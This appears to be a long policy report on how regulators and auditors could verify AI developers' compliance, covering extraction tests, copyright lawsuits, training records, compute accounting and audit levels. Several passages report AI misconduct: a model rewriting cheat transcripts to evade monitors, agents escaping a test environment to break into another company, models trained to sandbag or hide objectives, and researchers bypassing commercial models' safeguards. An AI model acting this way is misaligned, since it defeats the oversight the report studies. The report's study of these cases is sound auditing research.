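Some texts need no mark because the model has memorised them. Researchers call getting a model to reproduce such a text "extraction". A long enough match is convincing because so many other continuations were possible. Zhang and colleagues put the false positive rate at roughly the number of prompts the tester tried, divided by the number of plausible continuations. If only two tokens were plausible at each of 50 steps, there would be about a quadrillion possible passages, and a tester who tried a million prompts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the right one by luck.

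Real prose is less uniform than that, since some phrases are almost inevitable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the error rate. They gave a 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 model the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones that could not have been in it. They then checked whether the model continued each passage word for word.

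With continuations of 10 tokens, the model matched 7.54% of the training passages, but the false positive rate was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, or about 37 words, it matched 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the others. That 0.04% was two passages at most, and the one false positive behind it had probably been in the training data after all.

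A long match almost never misleads, but fewer than one passage in a hundred produces one. An owner with many texts can make up for this by testing more passages. At that rate, testing 100 would give about a 52% chance of at least one match, and testing 1,000 would make a match nearly certain. The owner should disclose how many it tried, because each attempt adds another chance of a false match. Failing to extract a passage does not show that the developer left it out of the training data.

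Some books are much easier to detect than others. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B by comparing each book with a newer one by the same author. They found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but effectively none of *Killer Instinct*. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The rest of the memorised text was detectable only from the model's probabilities, so an investigator with access to them can find far more than a customer can by asking questions.

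### Books from commercial models

Commercial systems have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied the opening words of a book, asked the system to continue, and kept asking for more. Two systems complied, and the researchers had to get round the safeguards of the other two. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

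Researchers recovered 95.8% of the text of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed, so the figures cannot be used to rank the companies. They are also not representative of books in general, since the researchers mostly chose titles that Llama was known to have memorised. Even so, most of their attempts on the eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. All four models are now old, and companies can tighten their safeguards without changing what they train on.

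*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned commercial models to expand plot summaries into full prose, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. It reported recovering as much as 85% to 90% of a book, with single passages longer than 460 words.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that the longest passages are genuine but rejects the percentages. The researchers counted any match of five words or more, pooled the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and wrote the prompts from summaries of the passages they hoped to recover. They did not run the same procedure on books published after the models' training. In 24 of the 243 results, they reported that a model had memorised 20% to 51% of a book even though it produced no matching passage longer than 20 words.

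Cooper says he published the critique because people planning lawsuits wanted to use the paper as evidence. He also co-authored competing studies, one with Ahmed and colleagues and one on Llama, but anybody can check the objection about five-word matches.

A recited passage shows only that the passage was in the training data, perhaps because a fan site quoted it. Ahmed and colleagues claim no more than that, except for the books they recovered almost whole. To prove that a developer downloaded a pirated copy, an owner needs other evidence, such as records the developer must hand over in a lawsuit.

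### How courts have treated recited text

German courts have given extraction the most weight. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely upheld claims against OpenAI for an injunction, information and damages, brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA had argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of lyrics by nine authors word for word in answer to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). OpenAI appealed the following month, according to the law firm MME (2026).

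In July 2026 the same court ruled against the music generator Suno. It heard research on extraction and concluded that the model itself contained copies of songs, much as an MP3 file contains a compressed recording, according to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter. The court also ordered Suno to disclose its illicit revenue, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). An English court had held, by contrast, that an image generator's model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs.

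In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, the law and computing scholars Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. American courts had not decided whether a model is a copy when the paper was published, but Lemley and Cooper expect them to treat a model as containing a work only if someone can extract it easily. Lemley has represented developers in several of these cases, but the prediction would still leave some models infringing.

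A rule that tied liability to memorised passages would give developers a reason to stop their models reciting text. That would remove the copyright owners' best evidence, even though the developers had trained on the same books as before.

In many American cases, however, the owner does not need to prove training. Lemley and Cooper note that developers concede they copied works into their training data and argue that this was fair use. Two federal judges accepted that argument in 2025, in suits against Anthropic and Meta, and both remarked that the plaintiff authors had not shown that the models could reproduce their books. The authors lost on whether training is fair use, so detection was not the binding constraint and a canary would not have helped them.

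### What marks cannot reach

Canaries and watermarks work only in text that the owner marked before the developer copied it. Books and articles already in circulation have no marks, and marking later editions does not protect the earlier ones. A mark is also evidence only about its owner's data, so it does not help owners who planted none. A newspaper that finds its canary in a model learns nothing about whether the developer also used medical records.

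A regulator could still use marks to enforce some data rules. If the law barred developers from training on certain virus research, the database's operators could put different canaries in each approved laboratory's copy. A match would show that a developer had used the data and which laboratory's copy it came from. A developer that cleaned or rewrote the data before training might escape detection.

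Like membership tests, planted marks and recited passages cannot show whether staff followed safety procedures. Marks can, however, help check safety test scores. Rastogi and colleagues could distinguish marked questions a model had trained on from similar ones it had not, which methods without marks could not reliably do. A testing body could therefore publish a marked version of a safety test and later check whether a developer had trained its model on the questions. That would expose a dishonestly high score, but it would not show whether the developer ran the test before release.

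## What can training records and computing power show?

Developers need records to train a model, because they have to restart runs that crash and compare experiments. These records can answer questions that tests of the finished model cannot. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, explains that a model's weights do not link back to the training data. Anyone who wants to know where a developer got a text therefore has to look at the developer's files or at traces the training run left elsewhere.

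### What a training run leaves behind

A data manifest lists the files a developer trained on, ideally with each file's source and how it was filtered. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Chip-hours measure how many chips the run occupied and for how long.

| Record | Who holds it | Rules it bears on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifest | Developer | Data rules | The developer can leave a collection off the list |
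| Code, settings and logs | Developer | Procedure rules | The saved version may differ from the one that ran |
| Checkpoints | Developer | Data and procedure rules | Developers may delete them to save space |
| Chip-hours, electricity use and cloud bills | Developer, data centre owner or cloud company | Scale rules | They do not show what the chips were computing |
| Usage logs of another company's model | The other company | Data rules | They do not show what a customer did with the answers |
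| Messages and approvals | Developer and its staff | All of them | Staff may not write a decision down |

Most of these records belong to the company with the strongest reason to alter them. They also become outdated. Hohensinner and colleagues note that data sources change and that earlier versions may become inaccessible, so a manifest that lists only web addresses may prove little two years later.

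### Checking a claimed training history

Suppose a regulator asks for a developer's records and receives a tidy list of licensed data. Proof-of-learning is a way to check such a history by repeating parts of it. A careful version works like this:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It also records the batches of text, code, settings and random numbers it used between one checkpoint and the next.
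2. It gives the regulator a digital fingerprint of these files, a short string that would change if anyone altered them.
3. The regulator then picks segments of the run at random. The developer can no longer tidy up the chosen segments, because the files would stop matching the fingerprint.
4. For each segment, an examiner loads the first checkpoint, repeats the recorded training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two sets of weights are almost the same, the segment passes.

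Repeating a sample costs far less than repeating the run. If a run of 10^26 operations has 10,000 segments, checking 100 of them takes 1% of the original computing power. That is about 23 days' work for 500 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second. If a share f of the segments is false and the examiner checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is roughly

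1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of the run that is false | Chance of detection with 20 checks | Chance of detection with 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% |

A developer that fabricated much of its training history would almost certainly fail a check of its records, but one that added a forbidden dataset to a single segment would probably pass. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limit in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. Their methods could verify a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it.

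Thousands of chips working together rarely produce exactly the same result twice, so the examiner also has to accept small differences in the last step's comparison. A forger could use that tolerance to build a false series of checkpoints, each close enough to the last to pass, or to devise data that pushes the weights in the right direction. Baker and colleagues list tests for such spoofed code and data among the problems researchers still have to solve.

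Proof-of-training-data aims to establish a broader claim, that a model came from a particular body of data and nothing else. It uses the same files and adds a loss-based check that takes less computation. A model tends to predict a batch of text slightly better just after training on it than later. An examiner can therefore measure each checkpoint's loss on the batches the developer says came immediately before it. If the developer swapped harmless texts into the records, the expected dip in loss will be missing.

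This is membership inference under much better conditions than an outsider has, because the examiner holds copies of the model from before and after each batch. It can expose a substitution, but it is much less able to detect an unlisted addition, because the examiner does not know which text to test.

Both schemes require the developer to hand over its most valuable secrets, or at least open them to inspection. They also need a great deal of storage. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes 2 terabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints would fill 20 petabytes. Both schemes check only the runs a developer discloses, so a company could present a clean history of one model while training another elsewhere.

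### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues address that problem for international agreements, where the cheat may be a government. They divide verification into four tasks, and a cheat will exploit whichever one inspectors do least thoroughly. Inspectors must confirm that declared training and use happened as described, and that the models, data and code involved meet the rules. They must also account for all activity in known data centres and check for hidden ones.

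The paper then describes six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four tasks by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and untrustworthy suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips exchange, and analysts compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
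| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate the total computing done, while secure chips check samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; inspectors need their own trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected, non-public channel | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
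| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Proof-of-learning belongs to the third layer. What Baker and colleagues call compute accounting compares the computing used by declared jobs with the metered total. If the declared jobs add up to less, the difference needs an explanation.

The paper rates the last three layers closest to ready because they need no new technology and could offer some assurance with little preparation. AI chips already commonly include some security features for cybersecurity reasons. But the paper concludes that the three technical layers "will likely be circumventable" without substantial progress in research and infrastructure.

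That verdict assumes a state determined to conceal a violation. A domestic regulator has an easier job with a company, because the company cannot order its electricity supplier to lie and its staff risk prosecution if they falsify records under investigation. But the gap for small violations remains, because the paper covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Skipping a safety test or using a few million forbidden words does not require that much computing power.

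### How well chips and bills reveal a large run

This kind of evidence works best for scale rules, which depend only on the amount of computing used. A company with 10,000 advanced chips would need almost four months to reach California's threshold. It would have to buy or rent the chips, power them and keep them away from other work, and hiding all of that from suppliers and staff would be hard.

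A company with 100,000 such chips could cross the threshold in less than 12 days. The run would use about 3% of the chips' annual capacity, so an estimate of the company's total computing that was off by 3% could miss it entirely. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. As clusters grow, a fixed threshold becomes easier to cross unnoticed.

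This matters less than it might seem, because the status of the largest developers is least in doubt. The uncertain cases are smaller companies, whose training runs would use a large share of their chips.

Chip-hours are only a rough guide to operations, however, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and how much depends on the job. In a year, the 10,000 chips would perform about 0.95 × 10^26 operations at 30% of their top speed and about 1.6 × 10^26 at 50%. The same chip-hours could therefore put a company on either side of California's threshold. Baker and colleagues list estimating a cluster's efficiency as another open problem.

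Cloud bills have an advantage over a developer's own logs because another company writes them and has its own reasons to keep them accurate. A bill for 30 million chip-hours would justify a letter from the Attorney General, but it would not show whether the customer trained one large model or twenty small ones. If a developer split its work between two cloud companies and its own data centre, the records at each would cover only part of the total. Later fine-tuning, which also counts in California, might happen months later on different machines.

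### What the authors' lawsuits uncovered

The best evidence of what records reveal for data rules comes from American copyright suits. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath.

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The court's *Order on Fair Use* described what the company's files contained. Anthropic downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate library Library Genesis (LibGen) in June 2021 and at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022, knowing that both sets were pirated. According to the court's *Order on Class Certification*, a co-founder told colleagues that the second library had arrived "just in time", and one replied "zlibrary my beloved", referring to Z-Library, the pirate site that the Mirror copied.

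Judge William Alsup, one of the two judges who accepted the fair use defence in 2025, still held that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate sites. The case depended on the dates, the sources and the company's state of mind, which no test of the finished model could have shown. A perfect membership test would have proved only that Anthropic trained on the books, which he found lawful.

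Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed 91% of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that she rejected arguments that the sum was too small. The settlement is 1,500 times California's maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53, but only 2% of the maximum statutory damages for that many books. The approval came five years after the first of these downloads.

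The facts came out more slowly in the suit that another group of authors brought against Meta in 2023. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let them add claims about torrenting, a method of sharing files in which a downloader's computer may also upload pieces to strangers. He did not blame them for the delay, because an earlier reference to torrenting in the case had indicated that Meta was not doing it, according to *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims* (2026), a summary by PayAuthors, a website that tracks such suits. The dispute over Meta's downloads continued after the company won on fair use in June 2025.

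A witness for Meta testified about the company's torrenting in August 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026), one engineer had directly downloaded about seven million LibGen files in 2023. Meta had no policy on torrenting until 2025. The witness said that any distribution by Meta was unintentional and that the engineers running the scripts had not understood the upload settings.

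He could not fill some of the gaps in the files. Leaders of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, had decided to use LibGen, but the company did not know which individuals approved it. It also did not know how much pirated material it had uploaded to others, so its expert will estimate the amount from Amazon's cloud bills and processing logs. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that in October the court ordered Meta to name everyone who approved the downloads. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that it deleted in July 2023. The names matter because a fine on the company alone may not deter its managers.

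Exposure in one case has already affected others. Seven related suits against Meta were under way by late October 2026, including the three described in PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026). Meta also seems to have changed its practice. In January 2025, its data catalogue listed the pirate library Anna's Archive as approved for Llama 4. According to the authors' filings, described in Entangled Text's *Meta called pirated book sites 'unsafe' and switched to scanning print books* (2026), a later internal slide deck called pirated book collections "unsafe" and cited the Anthropic ruling as a reason to buy and scan printed books instead.

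That account comes from one side of a lawsuit, and Meta is fighting to keep its lawyers' reasoning sealed. If the account is right, Meta reacted much as the paper mills in Shimshack and Ward's study did when a regulator fined a neighbour. A company that had never been sued might have kept similar files for years without outsiders learning of them, so these two cases cannot show how often such downloads go undetected.

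### Logs held by another company

Sometimes the victim holds the evidence, as can happen with distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

A company that sells access to a model can log each customer's questions, the answers, the time and the payment. An ordinary customer asks about its own business, while a distiller may send millions of varied questions, perhaps spread over many accounts that pay in the same way or are active at the same hours. The provider can spot such a pattern without the suspect's help, so distillation is one of the few data violations that the injured party may notice while it is happening.

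The logs show who collected the answers, if the provider can trace the accounts to their real owners. They do not show that anyone trained a model on them, since a rival might also buy answers to compare products. Showing training requires the suspect's own training records or a test of its model.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, developed a test for a related question, whether one model derives from another. They give the suspect model and a pool of candidate parents the same prompts and measure how much their answers differ. If one candidate's answers are closer to the suspect's than chance would explain, the test adds that candidate to a list of likely parents, removes it from the pool and repeats. It stops when no remaining candidate is closer than chance would explain.

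The method does well on small models. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, it found both in 96% of cases and listed 2.1 models on average. The researchers chose their models from 455 public ones, none with more than 3 billion weights.

The method of Qiu and colleagues doesn't fit the 2026 accusations well. It looks for models made by modifying another model's weights, such as by fine-tuning, whereas a distiller trains its own weights on another model's answers. The method's formal guarantee limits the chance of missing a true parent, but not the chance of naming a model that isn't the parent. Models that two companies trained on much the same web pages might also give similar answers without either company having copied the other. Hohensinner and colleagues add that material from one model can pass into the next through machine-written training data, so a developer could pick up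 a rival's answers indirectly from the open web.

### Mistakes that only the developer could see

For procedure rules, the clearest examples of what outsiders miss come from laboratories' reports of their own errors. Late in training, a model attempts tasks, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights towards higher scores. Recent models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. Researchers read this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They try to keep it away from the grader because the model may otherwise learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the text less reliable as a warning.

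In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the grading code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The affected tasks involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and technology problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the final model's reasoning.

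*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes two further lapses. A separate error in Opus 4.6 exposed the model's reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had unclear priorities about preventing this.

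Redwood estimates that inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders saw would probably have caught the 8% error, provided the inspector knew what to look for. Consistent with that estimate, the formula for checking training segments gives a 99.98% chance that at least one of the 100 samples would contain the 8% error, but only about a 1% chance for the smaller error. The 8% error persisted through three models even though a few hours of checking would probably have exposed it, and an outsider could not have done that checking without access to the samples.

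Anthropic's report also describes a test of how well the company's automated monitors detect cheating when they can read the training transcripts. The monitors caught about 90% of a set of realistic cheats often enough to rate them a severe problem. The researchers then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of cheats that the monitors had reliably caught, with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of those cheats then fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against these monitors, but a company trying to hide something from a regulator could make that kind of effort.

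OpenAI found a similar mistake by building a system that scans past training runs for reasoning exposed to grading. The problem affected up to 1.5% of episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm. Redwood reviewed a draft of the analysis and largely agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

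Redwood's review acknowledges that this agreement depends heavily on trust. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication, but it withheld the scale of this stage of training because the figure is commercially sensitive. Without it, an outsider cannot tell whether a small exposure was too small to matter. Redwood found the case reasonable if readers assume the best about what OpenAI left out, and "absolutely not convincing" if they assume it reported selectively.

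Neither company appears to have broken a law. But a developer would violate California's SB 53 if it made the same mistake after promising in its safety framework to keep reasoning away from graders. The Attorney General would most likely learn of the violation only if the developer looked for the error, found it and chose to publish it. Fining developers that disclose such errors could discourage them from looking.

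## How much would an audit catch?

Anthropic and OpenAI found their own training errors and chose to publish them. A law could instead require an audit by an outsider with the right to read a company's files, question its staff and examine its models. How much an auditor would find depends on what the company must show, how long the audit lasts and who hires the auditor.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

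Most outside checks on AI developers test a single model. For example, a tester asks the model for help with a cyberattack and scores the answers. Such a test can reveal a danger that the developer missed, but not whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised or whether customers get the version the tester saw. Even for a single model, it is notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what the testers want to know, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

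In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of the whole company, covering its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They call the mistake of judging a company by one of its parts an "abstraction error". For example, a developer's public chatbot may have strong safeguards while its own engineers use a more powerful model with few. Staff may loosen a filter a week after the tester has left. A company may guard its public service well but leave the model's weights where a thief could copy them.

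An auditor of the whole company can also compare its computing capacity with its declared projects, which may reveal an undeclared training run. Interviews may show that managers treat the written rules as optional.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. The costs and dates in this table are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

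| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively lying | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
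| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, logs and decisions | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

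Suppose a developer promised to test every new model for biological weapons risks before release, and skipped the test twice to meet a deadline. An AAL-1 auditor relies mainly on company statements, so paperwork that looked complete would hide the violations.

An AAL-2 auditor checks a sample of decisions against the records. If the developer made 40 release decisions that year and the auditor picked eight at random, the auditor would have about a 36% chance of picking at least one of the two bad ones. The samples of training logs could also expose a mistake like Anthropic's 8% grading error.

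If managers had forged the test results, an AAL-2 auditor would probably miss the violation. An AAL-3 auditor would have a much better chance of catching it, because they could check the forged results against the computing records, using methods like those for checking a claimed training history.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Audits at those levels would mostly catch carelessness and, like the statistical tests for training data, would be weakest against companies that break the rules on purpose.

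AAL-4 is meant to ensure that if a company broke any of the assumptions behind its main safety claims, auditors would find out quickly, before significant harm could occur. Nobody has carried out such an audit, and Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-4 looks infeasible today and AAL-3 at least very difficult. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from a larger market for audits, although the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

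### What outsiders get to see now

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access any customer can buy. They depended on the goodwill of AI companies, and sometimes on funding from them, and they produced one-off reports on particular models. Few looked at how a company made its safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues count only a handful of recent assessments as AAL-1, including one in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report.

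Outside investigators did not get much more access after a serious incident. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

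The incident did not trigger California's reporting duty either. Goyal and colleagues explain that SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. An auditor checking only whether OpenAI had complied with that duty would have found no violation.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers can measure how well auditors search a model by hiding a flaw in it and asking them to find it without saying what it is. In the best-known exercise of this kind, in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to do whatever the automated scorers used in training would rate highly, even when the ratings were odd, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. Three teams with the model's weights and training data discovered this hidden objective, but a fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not.

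Goyal and colleagues cite the exercise as a case where access made the difference, but only one team went without it. The result also does not show how much the weights helped compared with the training data, which contained documents describing the scorers' preferences. A dishonest developer would not hand over such documents.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried the exercise on a larger scale, using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and then trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was correct.

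The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the suspect model, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings of ordinary text, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. This method does not require the weights, but chatbot companies seldom let customers use their models this way.

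Tools that read the model's internal activity did less well. On the versions that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on harder ones they often made no difference or lowered it. Some tools turned up useful evidence that the agent failed to use, because it ignored the tools, could not tell the evidence from noise, or did not turn it into a guess. A more capable agent might do better.

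Success also depended on how the researchers planted the flaw. The best tool found 86.6% of flaws when the model learned the flawed behaviour from documents describing it and received the milder training against confession. Its advantage largely disappeared when the model learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. An auditor usually doesn't know how a flaw got there, so a single detection rate for model audits would mean little.

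The value of access also depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how much of the target model they could see and how many questions they could ask. More questions and more computing power helped most in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the model's internal activity was decisive in telling whether a developer had substituted the model's answer to a different question. For detecting lies, the first level of internal access gave most of the benefit.

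### Models that hide what they can do

The most discouraging result comes from a game about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. By sandbagging, a model that can help build a weapon might pass a safety test it should fail. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform unless a prompt contained a secret password. The other team had to identify them.

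Two of the five models were sandbagging. After 160 hours of work, the searchers had caught one, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models. They then had another 80 hours, in which they could train the models on a few correct answers and see whether the scores jumped. The training exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, so at least two honest models remained wrongly accused.

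| Exercise | What the searchers could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Questions only | 0 of 1 team found the flaw |
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams found it |
| AuditBench | Chat only | 35.5% of attempts succeeded |
| AuditBench | Chat plus the best tool | 58.0% of attempts succeeded |
| Sandbagging game, 160 hours | Questions and internal activity | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
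| Sandbagging game, 80 more hours | The same, plus further training of the models | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

A regulator that relied on the searchers' first verdict would have punished half the guilty and all the innocent, which is worse than not acting. The game involved too few models to give a reliable error rate, as Taylor and colleagues say, but it shows why an auditing exercise needs innocent cases. AuditBench had none, so its success rates don't measure how often an audit would produce false accusations.

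Taylor and colleagues also found a partial solution. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full abilities of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was a poor way to identify the sandbagging ones. But a regulator that only wants to know how dangerous a model is doesn't need to identify them, and could require developers to do this training before every test. The method might be less effective on models that underperform without being trained to, since the models in the game had learned a simple rule about a password.

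### What these exercises leave out

In all these exercises, the searchers received the right model. A real auditor might receive a different version from the one in use, or never learn that an internal model exists. AuditBench's agent was also told there was something to find, whereas a company auditor might spend weeks on a model with nothing wrong.

An audit's results can also depend on details that a law is unlikely to specify. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an automated auditor draws out of a model can depend on the context it receives, such as whether it has a real codebase to work with. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

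Most importantly for procedure rules, none of the exercises involved a company, so no team had to find a skipped test, a backdated approval or a manager who had told staff not to write something down. Nobody has yet planted violations in a company's records and measured how often AI auditors find them. Evidence about companies that hide things from inspectors has to come from other industries.

### Volkswagen and the test that cars could recognise

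From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls properly during the test but cut them back on the road, so the cars passed their tests for years.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had commissioned the work, and the results came out in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. California and federal regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars before it admitted in September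 2015 that it had used software to cheat. About 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

The researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheat without seeing any of the company's software, by measuring the cars under conditions it did not control. They could do this because anyone can buy a car and drive it. Repeating the laboratory test more often would not have exposed the cheat.

AI audits have the same problem. Taylor and colleagues note that advanced models can behave differently when they are being evaluated, even if nobody at the company intends it. A developer could also connect the auditor to a safer version than the one customers use, much as Volkswagen's software reduced emissions during tests. At AAL-2, auditors would develop a statistical signature of the model they examined and compare it with the model in public use.

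An auditor can come closest to the road test by questioning a model through an ordinary paid account, without telling the developer, and comparing the answers with those from the official test. This works only for released models, so an auditor has to test internal models inside the company.

### Who hires the auditor

Letting an auditor in is not enough if the auditor would rather not report what is there. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator, covering 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

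1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Other plants paid their auditors 24,000 rupees on average, which was probably less than it cost to take the measurements.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
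4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention.

The next table combines all the pollutants. Its last row is the number of violations auditors reported divided by the number engineers measured, which gives a rough detection rate if auditors never reported a clean plant as dirty.

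| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Approximate share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. They already knew how to measure pollution, so the difference came from their incentives.

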